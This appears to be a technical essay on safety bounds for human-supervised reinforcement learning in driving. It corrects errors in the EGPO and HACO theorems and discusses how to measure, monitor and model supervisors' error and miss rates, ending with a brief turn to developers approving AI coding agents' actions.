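The proof sums the advantages along a trip, weighting step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Each step adds $\gamma^{t+1}V_h(s_{t+1})$ and the next step subtracts it, so the sum reduces to the discounted count of actual failures minus $V_h(s_0)$. The average of this difference over trips is $V_b - V_h$. The lemma has the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ because it averages over states instead of taking a weighted sum over steps.

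Suppose the operator alone would fail with probability exactly 0.001 at every step, so $V_h(s)$ is 0.1 in every state. A safe action has an advantage of 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.001, and an unsafe one has an advantage of 0.999. If the combined policy takes unsafe actions at three steps in 1,000, its average advantage is 0.003 × 0.999 − 0.997 × 0.001 = 0.002. The lemma then gives 0.1 + 100 × 0.002 = 0.30, which matches the short derivation.

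Both papers next split the advantage according to who acts. Writing $\mathcal{A}_h(s)$ for the set of actions that the operator would let through,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}[A_h(s,a)]=\int_{\mathcal{A}_h(s)}\pi_n(a\mid s)\,A_h(s,a)\,da+G(s)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h}[A_h(s,a)]$$

The second term is zero because it is the operator's average advantage over their own policy, and an operator who acts now and keeps driving is just driving alone. Takeovers therefore add no risk beyond what $V_h$ already contains, and only the actions that the operator lets through can make the combined policy worse.

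Writing out the advantage in the first term gives three parts:

$$\underbrace{\int_{\mathcal{A}_h(s)}\pi_n\,c\,da}_{(a)}+\underbrace{\gamma\int_{\mathcal{A}_h(s)}\pi_n\,\mathbb{E}[V_h(s')]\,da}_{(b)}-\underbrace{\int_{\mathcal{A}_h(s)}\pi_n\,V_h(s)\,da}_{(c)}$$

Part (a) is the probability of a missed unsafe proposal. Part (b) is the operator's future risk after the action, and part (c) is the operator's future risk before it. Both proofs are correct up to this point.

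### EGPO's theorem

Peng and colleagues limit part (a) by ε/η, the largest volume of unsafe actions that can pass EGPO's test, which requires the expert's density for an action to be at least η. For part (b), they note that an expert who errs at a rate of at most ε has $V_h(s) \le \epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. They multiply this by K′, the largest volume of actions that the system lets through in any state. They drop part (c), which is safe because it can only lower the total. The result is

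$$V_b\le\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1+\frac{1}{\eta}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K'\right)$$

With ε = 0.001, η = 0.05 and K′ = 1, this comes to 0.1 × (1 + 20 + 99) = 12.0.

The proof removes the learned policy's density $\pi_n$ from both part (a) and part (b), as if it could never exceed 1. Steering and pedal position each range from −1 to 1, so the action space has an area of 4. A density that never exceeds 1 must spread over an area of at least 1, so in every state the policy would have to spread its probability over at least a quarter of the action space. A policy that usually picks actions close to one another has a much higher peak density. For example, a two-dimensional Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction has a peak density of 1/(2π × 0.01), or about 16.

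The mistake probably comes from the definition of the expert, where Peng and colleagues describe the expert's density for an action as a probability between 0 and 1.

This gap makes the theorem false. Suppose that every state has a patch of unsafe actions with an area of 0.02, and that the expert's density on it is 0.05. The expert then chooses from the patch with probability 0.001, which satisfies the assumption, and the system allows every action in the patch. A learned policy that always chooses from the patch fails at every step, so V is 100. The theorem bounds V by 12.0 if K′ is 1, and by 41.7 if K′ is 4, its largest possible value.

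There are at least two ways to repair it. One is to let the vehicle choose from a finite list of actions, so that the expert assigns each a real probability. If an unsafe action passed the test, the expert would have to choose it with probability at least η = 0.05, but the expert's error rate is at most ε = 0.001. So no unsafe action can pass, and V is at most ε/(1 − γ) = 0.1. This works whenever η is larger than ε and each action is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe.

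The other repair keeps continuous actions and changes the test. The system lets an action through only if the expert's density for it is at least η times the *learned policy's* density. The system can check this because it has both policies. The probability that the learned policy proposes an unsafe action that passes the test is then at most 1/η times the expert's probability of an unsafe action, or ε/η. The short derivation gives V ≤ (ε + ε/η)/(1 − γ) = 2.1, which no longer depends on the tolerance K′.

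Peng and colleagues present an experiment as support for the theorem. They replaced their expert with two weaker ones, which completed 60% and 30% of test trips, and found that better experts led to fewer violations in training. That result supports the idea that safety in training depends on the expert, but it fits any other bound that rises with ε equally well. It also doesn't test the terms with η and K′.

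### HACO's theorem

HACO puts a person in the expert's place, so κ replaces ε/η as the limit on part (a). The theorem that Li and colleagues state is

$$V_b\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\epsilon+\kappa+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon^2}{1-\gamma}K'\right]$$

The proof has the same fault as EGPO's, since it drops the policy's density from parts (a) and (b). Its last step contains a further mistake. The penultimate line reads

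$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\kappa+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}K'\right]$$

and the final line should only rearrange it. Instead, the ε in front of K′ becomes ε². Nothing earlier in the proof produces a second factor of ε, and at the same point in EGPO's proof Peng and colleagues correctly keep a single ε.

The extra factor changes the result considerably. With K′ = 1, the theorem as printed gives 100 × (0.003 + 0.000099), or 0.31, while the penultimate line gives 100 × (0.003 + 0.099), or 10.2. A vehicle that fails at every step has a V of 100. The theorem therefore appears to guarantee a V at least 300 times lower, but the proof supports only a factor of about ten.

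The printed formula also makes the operator's tolerance seem to have almost no effect on the bound. If the supervisor becomes more lenient and K′ rises from 1 to 4, the printed bound rises only from 0.31 to 0.34, while the bound from the penultimate line rises from 10.2 to 39.9.

The public record lists only one version of the preprint by Li and colleagues, dated 17 February 2022, so they have not corrected it there. *HAIM-DRL*, published two years later by a different group, repeats the theorem with the same ε² and also omits the density. Because it uses the same proof, it does not independently confirm the result.

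Whether the printed theorem is true depends on which κ it uses. With the original κ, a volume, it is false for the same reason as EGPO's, even for policies that choose unsafe actions only some of the time. Suppose the supervisor overlooks a patch of unsafe actions with an area of 0.002, as the assumption allows. If the patch is a disc and the policy's proposals are centred on it with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 3% of them are unsafe and get through, about 16 times the supposed limit of 0.2%. With a standard deviation of 0.01, 96% do. HACO rewards the entropy (randomness) of the policy's actions, which encourages the policy to spread them out but does not cap their density in any given state.

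With the repaired κ, the printed theorem is true, although its proof doesn't show it. The short derivation already gives the bound (ε + κ)/(1 − γ), and the printed formula only adds a nonnegative tolerance term, so it is also a valid bound. The tolerance term is unnecessary because a lenient supervisor endangers the vehicle only by letting more unsafe actions through, and κ already counts those.

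Keeping the density in the proof repairs the longer route, but the result remains weak. The probability that the learned policy proposes an action the operator lets through is at most 1, so 1 takes the place of K′ in part (b). The bound simplifies to

$$V_b\le\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

which again equals 10.2 with the example rates, now for any tolerance. The gap between 10.2 and 0.30 comes from dropping part (c). In the earlier example, in which the operator's future risk is 0.1 in every state, a safe action changes that risk by −0.001. Without part (c), the same action counts as adding 0.099. The proof charges the operator's entire future risk again at every step, and the discount weights multiply that charge by 100.

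Dropping part (c) also hides any benefit from sharing control. An action by the learned policy can have a negative advantage, which may make the combined policy safer than the operator alone. Peng and colleagues report almost no collisions per trip in training, although their expert averaged 1.26 alone in tests. The lemma allows for such an outcome, but neither theorem can be used to predict it, because both bounds start from the limit on the expert's own failures and only add to it.

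### When only an average bound is available

The short derivation needs uniform bounds only because it makes a claim about every state. If an engineer knows both error rates as averages over the states that the combined policy visits, the same derivation gives the same formula for V, with the averages in place of ε and κ. The averages have to weight steps as V does, and the operator's average has to cover the steps on which the operator is in control. Multiplying an average error rate by an average takeover rate would be wrong, because operators take over mostly in dangerous situations, where they are also most likely to make mistakes.

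More often, the engineer knows how the operator performs when driving alone. Suppose the earlier supervisor, who errs half the time in emergencies and never otherwise, faces an emergency in one step out of a thousand when driving alone. With a uniform ε of 0.5, the short derivation cannot limit V to less than 50. The average error rate of 0.0005 is far lower, but it holds only for the states that the supervisor's own driving produces.

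An average that is small over the states one policy visits can be large over the states another visits, which Kakade and Langford call a "measure mismatch". Their theorem accounts for it with the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities of being in any given state. The same method works here. If the combined policy is at most ten times as likely as the operator alone to be in any state, the operator's average error rate rises to at most 0.005. If the learned policy reaches states that the operator never gets into, the ratio is infinite and the original average gives no useful bound.

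The performance-difference lemma avoids the ratio. It starts from $V_h$, the operator's average failure count when driving alone, which here is 0.0005 × 100 = 0.05. It then adds the average advantage of the actions that the operator lets through. If such an action leads from ordinary traffic into an emergency, κ doesn't count it, because the action is not itself unsafe. But the operator now has a one-in-two chance of failing, so the advantage is about 0.49. If the learned policy causes one such extra emergency every thousand steps and the operator takes over in all of them, the lemma adds 100 × 0.001 × 0.49, or about 0.05, and V is about 0.10. This is correct, since there are now twice as many emergencies and the operator still fails in half of them.

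The longer route is therefore useful when the operator's record is good on average but no acceptable uniform bound exists. Its price is a different assumption about interventions. Instead of a limit on missed unsafe actions, it needs a limit on how much the actions that pass increase the operator's future risk. If their advantage is at most δ on average, then

$$V_b\le V_h+\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

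With δ = 0.0001, the supervisor in the example would have a V of at most 0.06. A person at the wheel does not calculate δ, and an observer can't determine it from a recording, because it depends on what would have happened if the person had kept driving from that point.

An automatic rule for takeovers can enforce such a limit, to the extent that its estimates of future risk are accurate. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023), which trains a "student" policy under an imperfect "teacher", derives a bound of this kind. The combined policy's expected cost in training is at most the sum of three terms: the teacher's own expected cost, a multiple of the threshold for intervention, and the amount by which the combined policy outperforms the teacher in reward. The bound uses the teacher's average cost, so it doesn't need an error rate that holds in every state.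 Because of the third term, the safety guarantee weakens as the combined policy gets better at its task.

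## Measuring the operator's error rate

An operator who drives 10,000 steps without an unsafe action has an observed error rate of zero. But an operator whose true rate is 0.0001 has more than a one-in-three chance of doing the same. A guarantee therefore needs an upper confidence limit, roughly the highest true rate that is plausible given the observations.

### From a count to an upper limit

Suppose an operator is in control for n steps and takes k unsafe actions. If every step carries the same error probability p, independently of the others, k has a binomial distribution. The exact 95% upper limit, or Clopper–Pearson limit, is the value of p that solves

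$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

After a test with k errors, the upper limit on the operator's error rate is set so that, at any higher rate, k or fewer errors would occur less than 5% of the time. Whatever the true rate is, this method gives a limit below it in at most 5% of tests.

If the operator makes no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-p)^n=0.05$, and p is very close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The required rate from the previous section is about 0.00001 per step, so an operator would have to drive for 300,000 steps without an error, or 8.3 hours at 10 steps a second. Each error during the test increases the number of steps needed.

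| Unsafe actions observed | 95% upper limit | Steps needed for a limit of 0.00001 | Time at 10 steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 | 8.3 hours |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 | 13.2 hours |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 | 17.5 hours |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,051,000 | 29.2 hours |

An operator needs an error rate far below the limit to have a good chance of passing. An operator with half the permitted rate has a 22% chance of completing 300,000 steps without an error, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance.

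Only steps on which the operator is in control count toward ε. These made up about 28% of the steps in Li and colleagues' sessions, so collecting 300,000 of them would take 36 sessions of 50 minutes. κ depends instead on the steps on which the learned policy drives. If the two rates share the budget of 0.00001 equally, and both limits must hold together with 95% confidence, each rate needs about 738,000 errorless steps, or 20.5 hours.

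Counting the combined policy's unsafe actions would be quicker, taking 300,000 steps in total, but the result applies only to the learned policy tested. Separate figures for the operator's errors and miss rate are more useful if that policy will change.

Hoeffding's inequality is an alternative to the exact limit. For n independent observations between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls below the true mean by t or more is at most $\exp(-2nt^2)$. The inequality also works for quantities that are not simple counts, such as a trip's discounted failure count divided by its maximum of 100. For rare errors it needs far more data than the exact limit, because it must also hold for error rates near one half, where averages fluctuate most. Showing a rate below 0.00001 this way would take 15 billion steps without an error, or about 47 years of driving.

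*Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, by Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, uses Hoeffding's inequality to decide how much data a model of the user needs. Five people steered a simulated wheelchair around a moving obstacle, and three directed a simulated drone. The quantity of interest was the probability of completing the task safely, as predicted by the model and as it would be for the real person. To keep the two within 0.05 of each other with 99% confidence, the paper requires 1,060 demonstrations. The two-sided form of the inequality gives the same number:

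$$n=\frac{\ln(2/0.01)}{2\times0.05^{2}}\approx1{,}060$$

The sample size grows with the inverse square of the deviation, so a deviation of 0.001 requires 2,500 times as many demonstrations as a deviation of 0.05, or about 2.6 million.

Cubuktepe and colleagues define n as the number of individual commands but then call the 1,060 "demonstrations", so it is unclear whether a demonstration is one command or a whole trip. At 10 commands a second, 2.6 million commands take 74 hours, but the same number of 100-second trips takes more than eight years. Counting whole trips is safer, because the inequality requires independence and commands within a trip depend on one another. The calculation also assumes that the person intends every command to satisfy the specification, which excludes some of the errors a safety guarantee is meant to cover.

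A deviation of 0.05 is reasonable for the wheelchair, where one participant's model completed the task safely with probability 0.546 and the specification required 0.7. The same deviation would be useless for a per-step error rate of 0.00001, which is 5,000 times smaller.

### Why the limit is only an average

Suppose an emergency that lasts one step arises once in 500,000 steps, and the operator errs in half of these emergencies. The operator's average error rate is 0.000001, which is below 0.00001, and the operator has a 74% chance of passing the 8.3-hour test. But the smallest uniform bound is still 0.5. A longer test would measure the average more precisely but would not lower the uniform bound.

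The calculation for an errorless test has the same limitation. If the operator's error probability were at least $p$ on each of $n$ steps, the chance of no errors would be at most $(1-p)^n$. An errorless test is therefore evidence that the error probability is below $p$ on at least one step, but a uniform bound requires it to be below $p$ on every step.

If an operator handles 299 staged emergencies in a simulator without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate in such emergencies is 1%. If emergencies make up at most one step in 1,000, they contribute at most 0.00001 to the average error rate. The simulator can also insert unsafe proposals to test how often the operator fails to intervene. If the operator misses none of 149 such proposals, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 2%.

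These limits are still averages, now over the staged situations. People who expect an emergency may also react faster than they would on an ordinary drive. How often emergencies occur must be measured separately, with the learned policy that will be in use.

Testing one supervisor for several hours also provides little evidence about other supervisors. If one in ten is dangerously inattentive, a test of one person chosen at random has a 90% chance of missing the problem. To show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of supervisors exceed the permitted error rate, an engineer would have to test 59 chosen at random and find that none exceeds it. Even if 8.3 hours were enough to check each person, the tests would take 490 hours of driving.

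### What the HACO experiment measured

Li and colleagues ran their main experiment in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates road layouts automatically. They used 50 scenes for training and another 50 for testing, and placed moving vehicles, traffic cones and warning triangles along the roads. One person supervised each run and took over by pressing a paddle beside the steering wheel. Each session lasted about an hour and was followed by at least three hours of rest.

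The researchers repeated the experiment three times. They also recorded about an hour of human driving and tested the learned policy without a supervisor.

| Who drove | Amount of driving | Safety violations | Trips that reached the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and learned policy, in training | 30,000 steps in about 50 minutes, of which 8,316 ± 498 by the supervisor | 30.14 ± 11.36 per run | Not reported |
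| Human alone | About 36,000 steps | 0.16 ± 0.61 per trip | 98% |
| Learned policy alone | Test scenes | 0.79 ± 0.31 per trip | 83% ± 4% |

A safety violation here is a collision with a vehicle or an obstacle. Departures from the road don't count, although they are unsafe in the running example, so the figures may understate the number of unsafe actions.

The combined policy's realised violation rate, 30.14/30,000 or about 0.001 per step, is a hundred times the required 0.00001. The published totals could mean that every violation happened while the supervisor was in control, with an average supervisor error rate of 0.0036 and no missed interventions. They could also mean that every violation happened while the learned policy was driving, with a missed-intervention rate of 0.0014 and no unsafe moves by the supervisor. HACO's training data record whether the supervisor intervened at each step,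 but not whether a collision followed. A trial meant to support values of ε and κ should log both interventions and collisions.

A later study from the same line of research, *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025), gives a rough check on these numbers. Its five participants were college students with driving licences, and each completed at least 10 successful practice trips before the experiments. In MetaDrive, using a keyboard instead of a wheel, a human driving alone crashed 39 times in 30,000 steps, or 0.0013 times per step. The study also reports 0.39 crashes per trip, so a trip lasted about 300 steps. If Li and colleagues' trips were about as long, their human driver's 0.16 violations per trip come to about 0.0005 per step. The combined policy's 0.001 lies between the two human rates, so the evidence doesn't show whether supervised training was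 safer or more dangerous than a person driving alone.

The same study reran HACO with a keyboard and recorded 130 crashes in 40,000 steps, or 0.0033 per step, more than three times the original rate. The human was in control for 48% of the steps, up from 28% in the original experiment. The cause of these increases is uncertain because this was a single run and both the people and the control device had changed. The study's own training method had 76.8 ± 9.3 crashes in 40,000 steps, or 0.0019 per step. *HAIM-DRL* reports human involvement closer to the original experiment's, with the human in control for 7,759 ± 462 of 30,000 steps (about 26%) across five runs of about 65 minutes.

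The spread between HACO's runs suggests that errors may cluster. If violations were independent, run totals with a mean of 30.14 would have a standard deviation of about 5.5, the square root of the mean. The reported standard deviation is 11.36, about twice that. Independent errors would produce a spread this large in only about 1.4% of three-run experiments. But three runs are far too few to estimate the true spread, and the totals can't be raw counts, since three whole numbers cannot average 30.14. The later study shows little sign of clustering. Its standard deviation was 9.3, and independent errors would have given 8.8.

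Clustering makes the usual upper limits too low. If an engineer treats the three runs as 90,000 independent steps with about 90 violations, the 95% upper limit is 0.0012 per step. Treating each run as a single observation, and assuming roughly normal totals, raises the limit to 0.0016. The effect is larger for the errorless test. Bursts of about four errors would produce a standard deviation twice the expected one, and the test would have to last about four times as long to catch the first burst, or some 36 hours instead of 8.3.

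### Human reliability analysis

When a trial is impractical, engineers in nuclear power and some other industries estimate human error probabilities from a description of the task and the working conditions. Three established methods start from a nominal probability for the type of task and adjust it.

The oldest of the three is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). An analyst breaks a task into steps, looks up a nominal error probability for each, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the results in a tree of possible outcomes. THERP also allows for errors that make further errors more likely. If a second error has nominal probability N but depends strongly on the first, the analyst replaces N with (1 + N)/2. A supervisor with a nominal 1% chance of missing each hazard therefore has about a 50% chance of missing the second after missing the first. This crudely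 represents the supervisor from the earlier section who looks at a phone for a whole trip, but it avoids multiplying 1% by 1% as if the two misses were independent.

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) provides nominal probabilities for a handful of generic tasks and a list of conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, m, and the analyst judges what proportion, a, of the full effect applies:

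$$p=p_0\prod_i\big[(m_i-1)\,a_i+1\big]$$

For a routine, practised task with a nominal error probability of 0.02, a shortage of time can multiply that probability by up to 11. If the analyst judges that 40% of the effect applies, the multiplier is 5 and the error probability is 0.10. Another analyst who chose 80% would get 0.18 for the same task.

SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is simpler. As Boring and Blackman explain, it has separate nominal error rates for cognitive and action-oriented tasks, which the analyst multiplies by values for eight factors. Most multipliers represent nominal, degraded or severely degraded performance, and some represent better-than-usual performance. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has five steps: the analyst classifies the task as diagnosis, action or both; rates the factors; calculates the adjusted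 probability; accounts for dependence between errors; and applies a minimum value.

SPAR-H sets the nominal error probability at 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. High stress multiplies the probability by 2 and fatigue multiplies it by 5, so a tired supervisor taking over under high stress has a 0.01 probability of a wrong action. If there is only just enough time to act, a further factor of 10 applies. With three unfavourable factors, SPAR-H also uses a correction that keeps the result below 1, which gives 0.09.

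These probabilities are per task, so they can't be used as values for ε, which is per step. In the vehicle example, the closest equivalent of a task is a takeover. With one takeover per trip, an error probability of 0.01 would use up all of a 1% failure budget for the trip, before counting any missed interventions.

In *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) criticise early methods for estimating human error rates, in which they include THERP and SPAR-H, for inconsistent expert judgement, insufficient validation against simulator data and questionable psychological assumptions. They also fault HEART for relying on the user's judgement, and SPAR-H for adapting poorly to complex tasks that depend heavily on context.

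More recently, the NRC has tried to support its error probabilities with better evidence. Its newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, models a human action through five functions, from detection to coordination between teams, and calculates the error probability from the ways each can fail. The supporting data include operating records, simulator results and published experiments, although expert judgement is still one of the sources. The NRC also funded Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for how IDHEAS-ECA adjusts probabilities for different conditions. The broader data are an improvement, but they don't by themselves show that the predictions are accurate for a driver with a second to react.

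Human reliability analysis is most useful for planning a trial. If fatigue and time pressure dominate the estimate, the trial should include tired supervisors and hazards that appear late enough to leave little time to respond. An estimate from tables alone cannot justify a per-step error rate of 0.00001.

### Checking the rate during use

The operator's error rate can change after release, so someone has to keep counting errors. Recalculating the ordinary 95% limit after every trip doesn't work, because each recalculation is another chance to get a misleading result. A sequential test accounts for this repeated checking.

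One such test compares an acceptable rate, $r_0$, with a rate that would be clearly unacceptable, $r_1$. After n steps and k errors, the evidence for the higher rate is approximately

$$L=\left(\frac{r_1}{r_0}\right)^{k}e^{-(r_1-r_0)\,n}$$

The monitor raises an alarm when L reaches 20. If the error probability never exceeds $r_0$, the chance that L ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however long the monitoring lasts. The errors need not be independent, as long as the probability at each step stays within $r_0$ whatever happened before. This condition is the strong form of the assumption from the template. An alarm is therefore direct evidence against that uniform bound, but no amount of errorless driving can confirm it.

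With $r_0$ = 0.00001 and $r_1$ = 0.0001, every error multiplies L by 10, and every hour without an error divides it by about 26. Two errors in the first 30 minutes or three in the first 72 minutes raise an alarm.

This test is slow to detect a change after a long period without errors. After 10 errorless hours, L is so small that it would take 16 errors in quick succession to trigger the alarm. The usual remedy is to reset L to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so that past good driving does not offset new errors. False alarms then become inevitable in the long run. If the operator errs at exactly the acceptable rate, a second error follows within 30 minutes of the first about 16% of the time, so there would be a false alarm roughly every 17 hours of driving. Raising the threshold from 20 to 100 makes false alarms rarer, but an alarm then requires at least three errors.

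Counting only collisions as errors would mean waiting for collisions to happen, and even two is too many. Under the template, every exit from R, the set of recoverable states, counts as an error, so evidence comes earlier. A wider margin provides it earlier still. In the example of the car approaching a wall, R excludes distances below 53 metres. A driver who took two seconds to respond instead of one would need 75 metres. An engineer could record a near miss whenever the car gets closer than 75 metres at full speed but brakes before reaching 53.

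Suppose near misses occur once in 1,000 steps, or 36 times an hour. An engineer will usually notice within an hour if that rate doubles, but would need tens of hours to detect a doubling of the error rate from 0.00001. Counting near misses doesn't shorten the initial measurement, however. To show that at most one in 100 turns into an error, the engineer needs to observe about 300 near misses without an error, which takes the same 300,000 steps as before.

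A fall in near misses is also ambiguous. The learned policy may have improved while the supervisor has stopped paying attention, so that fewer hazards arise but a larger share of them lead to errors. A rise in near misses should therefore be able to trigger a pause in operation, but a fall should not be a reason to relax the limit.

The engineer has to fix the stopping rules before collecting any data, including for the initial test. Suppose a team plans to drive 300,000 steps without an error, but extends the test to 474,000 steps after one error and to 630,000 after a second. Each figure comes from the table above and is correct for a test whose length was fixed in advance. But with these extensions, an operator whose true error rate is exactly 0.00001 has a 9% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the team wants three chances to pass, it can divide the 5% equally among them, which lengthens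 the first stage to about 409,000 error-free steps, or 11.4 hours.

For use on the road, the rule should state the following in advance:

1. which events count as errors and near misses, and who classifies them from the recordings without knowing how close the count is to the threshold;
2. the values of $r_0$ and $r_1$, the alarm threshold, and the number of near misses an hour that triggers a pause;
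3. what happens after an alarm, such as an immediate end to shared driving on public roads;
4. what has to happen before driving resumes.

A sensible requirement for the last item is a new measurement under the conditions in which the alarm occurred. Errorless steps from before the alarm should not count towards it, because the alarm is evidence that the operator's error rate has changed since then.

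## When the assumed rate can be expected to hold

A measured error rate describes the people, hazards and controls in one trial. It applies to everyday use only if these stay much the same, and the automation can change them. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025), a paper on verifying shared-control systems, points out that the automation's actions influence what the user does, and that logs of observed behaviour may lack rare actions that are critical for safety.

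For the supervised vehicle, a small error rate is plausible under five conditions, each of which can fail:

1. **The supervisor is trained and rested.** Training fails if it covers ordinary traffic but not the hazards that the learned policy creates. Rest wears off during a shift.
2. **The supervisor can see the hazard.** A parked van may hide a pedestrian, or the policy may give no outward sign of what it is about to do.
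3. **There is time to respond.** The car may be going too fast, or a warning may come too late.
4. **The situation is recoverable.** If the vehicle has already left R, the set of recoverable states, even a perfect response comes too late.
5. **The trial used the same controls and the same kind of people.** A product may have a different warning sound from the prototype, and its buyers may be less practised than the test drivers.

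If one condition fails, the error rate can be close to 1 even if the others hold fully. For example, an alert expert with a clear view can't stop a car in less than its braking distance.

### Takeovers select hard states

Suppose an operator errs with probability 0.0001 in ordinary states and 0.9 in hard ones, such as a skid on ice. If hard states make up 0.1% of driving, the average error rate is 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9, or about 0.001. A supervisor does not take over at random moments, however. If 20% of takeovers occur in hard states, the error rate at the moment of takeover is

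$$0.8\times0.0001+0.2\times0.9\approx0.18$$

The operator's first action after a takeover is unsafe at 180 times the average rate. If a vehicle has one takeover per trip, an engineer who used the average would expect an unsafe first action in one trip in 1,000, but it would happen in nearly one trip in five. The smallest uniform bound on this operator's error rate is 0.9, which is too high to be useful.

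A better learned policy can raise the error rate at takeover further. Of every 100 takeovers, 80 occur in ordinary states and 20 in hard ones. If the policy learns to avoid 70 of the ordinary ones, 30 takeovers remain, 20 of them in hard states. The error rate at takeover rises from 0.18 to 0.60, although the operator is no worse and the number of errors is still about 18. Someone who saw only one of these changes would wrongly conclude from the error rate that the operator had deteriorated, or from the number of takeovers that the vehicle had become much safer.

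An engineer can avoid both mistakes by measuring the error rate separately in ordinary and hard states, and measuring how often takeovers occur in each with the learned policy that will be in use. Earlier takeovers can also lower the error rate at takeover. If the supervisor acts early enough that only 2% of takeovers occur in hard states, the rate falls to about 0.018 with no change in skill.

Hard moments may also come in bursts. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, predicted the errors of AI software agents with and without the history of earlier errors. Including the history improved the predictions both on 78 recorded coding sessions containing 52 errors and on 9,017 benchmark decisions, 270 of which were failures. The analysis was exploratory and some labels were provisional, so it doesn't establish that one error causes the next. For a supervisor,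 an unsafe proposal is still a sign that another may follow soon. Yan and colleagues also note that late detection can let errors accumulate before the person takes over. A miss rate measured on isolated hazards may therefore understate how often a supervisor misses a hazard while still dealing with the previous one.

### Time to respond

Much of the evidence on response times comes from conditionally automated cars, which drive themselves until they signal the driver to take over. The driver may be reading or watching a film at that moment. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers recorded, the means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

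The template in the earlier section allowed the supervisor one second to respond. At 80 km/h, a driver who takes 2.72 seconds to respond travels about 60 metres before braking and another 31 metres while braking, so they would have to start responding 91 metres from a wall, compared with 53 metres in the template. A supervisor with both hands on the wheel should be quicker than a driver who is reading, but the one-second figure still needs to be measured. The mean is the wrong statistic for this because if one takeover in 100 takes longer than the time available, the operator fails in at least 1% of takeovers, even if the average is short.

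*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) draws on earlier simulator studies to argue that takeover time alone does not describe safety, which also depends on how well the driver understands the situation. A driver who grabs the wheel after half a second and swerves into the next lane has responded quickly but still made an error of action. Trials should therefore also record what happens after the takeover, including how hard the driver brakes and how close the car comes to other vehicles.

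Some production systems give drivers almost no time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real vehicles in situations at the limits of what their lane-keeping could handle. On average, one issued a takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. At 10 decisions a second, that is about five decisions. Drivers who wait for such a request will usually be too late, so their safety depends on noticing the problem themselves.

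Trial conditions can also make operators seem more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study at Delft University of Technology, each participant went through nine takeovers, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had started. This design suited the study's purpose of comparing traffic densities and distracting tasks, but a car owner may go six months without a takeover request.

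### Attention and fatigue

People become worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces this finding to laboratory studies that Mackworth began publishing in 1948. His participants watched a simulated radar display for infrequent signals, and according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, their accuracy dropped markedly within the first 30 minutes. The training sessions in HACO lasted about 50 minutes, so a similar drop could occur well before a session ends.

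According to Klein and Feltmate, detections may drop because the observer becomes less able to tell a signal from its background, or because the observer demands stronger evidence before responding. The two differ in a record of takeovers because a supervisor who demands more evidence also makes fewer needless takeovers, which looks like growing skill. An engineer who sees needless takeovers decline during a session should therefore check the miss rate with staged hazards before treating the decline as an improvement.

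Some researchers doubt that the effect matters outside the laboratory. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports Hancock's argument that the decline results from artificially making people keep watch. The review replies that studies of automated driving have consistently found that drivers get worse at detecting critical events over time, and that surveillance and military monitoring show similar declines. This is good evidence that the problem exists on the road, but it does not give a value an engineer could use for κ, because the size of the decline depends on the task.

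Better automation can make supervision harder. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how automation that very rarely fails turns operators from active controllers into passive supervisors, who then have trouble understanding a failure and choosing the right response. Suppose, hypothetically, that a learned policy's rate of unsafe proposals falls from one in 1,000 steps to one in 10,000, while the supervisor's miss rate rises from 2% to 20%. κ stays at 0.00002, and the tenfold improvement is lost. A guarantee that credits the improvement in full assumes that the miss rate doesn't rise at all.

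HACO produces this situation by design, since it trains the policy to need fewer takeovers. Li and colleagues report that the share of steps under human control fell gradually during training, so their supervisors had less to do as the session went on and they grew more tired. The published totals combine the beginning and end of each session, so they can't show whether misses became more common.

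### Approving the actions of software agents

Some of the most direct recent measurements of missed interventions involve AI coding agents, which write and run code for a developer and ask permission before certain actions. A developer who approves a dangerous action has missed an intervention. Unlike a car, the agent waits for an answer, so the developer can take as long as they want.

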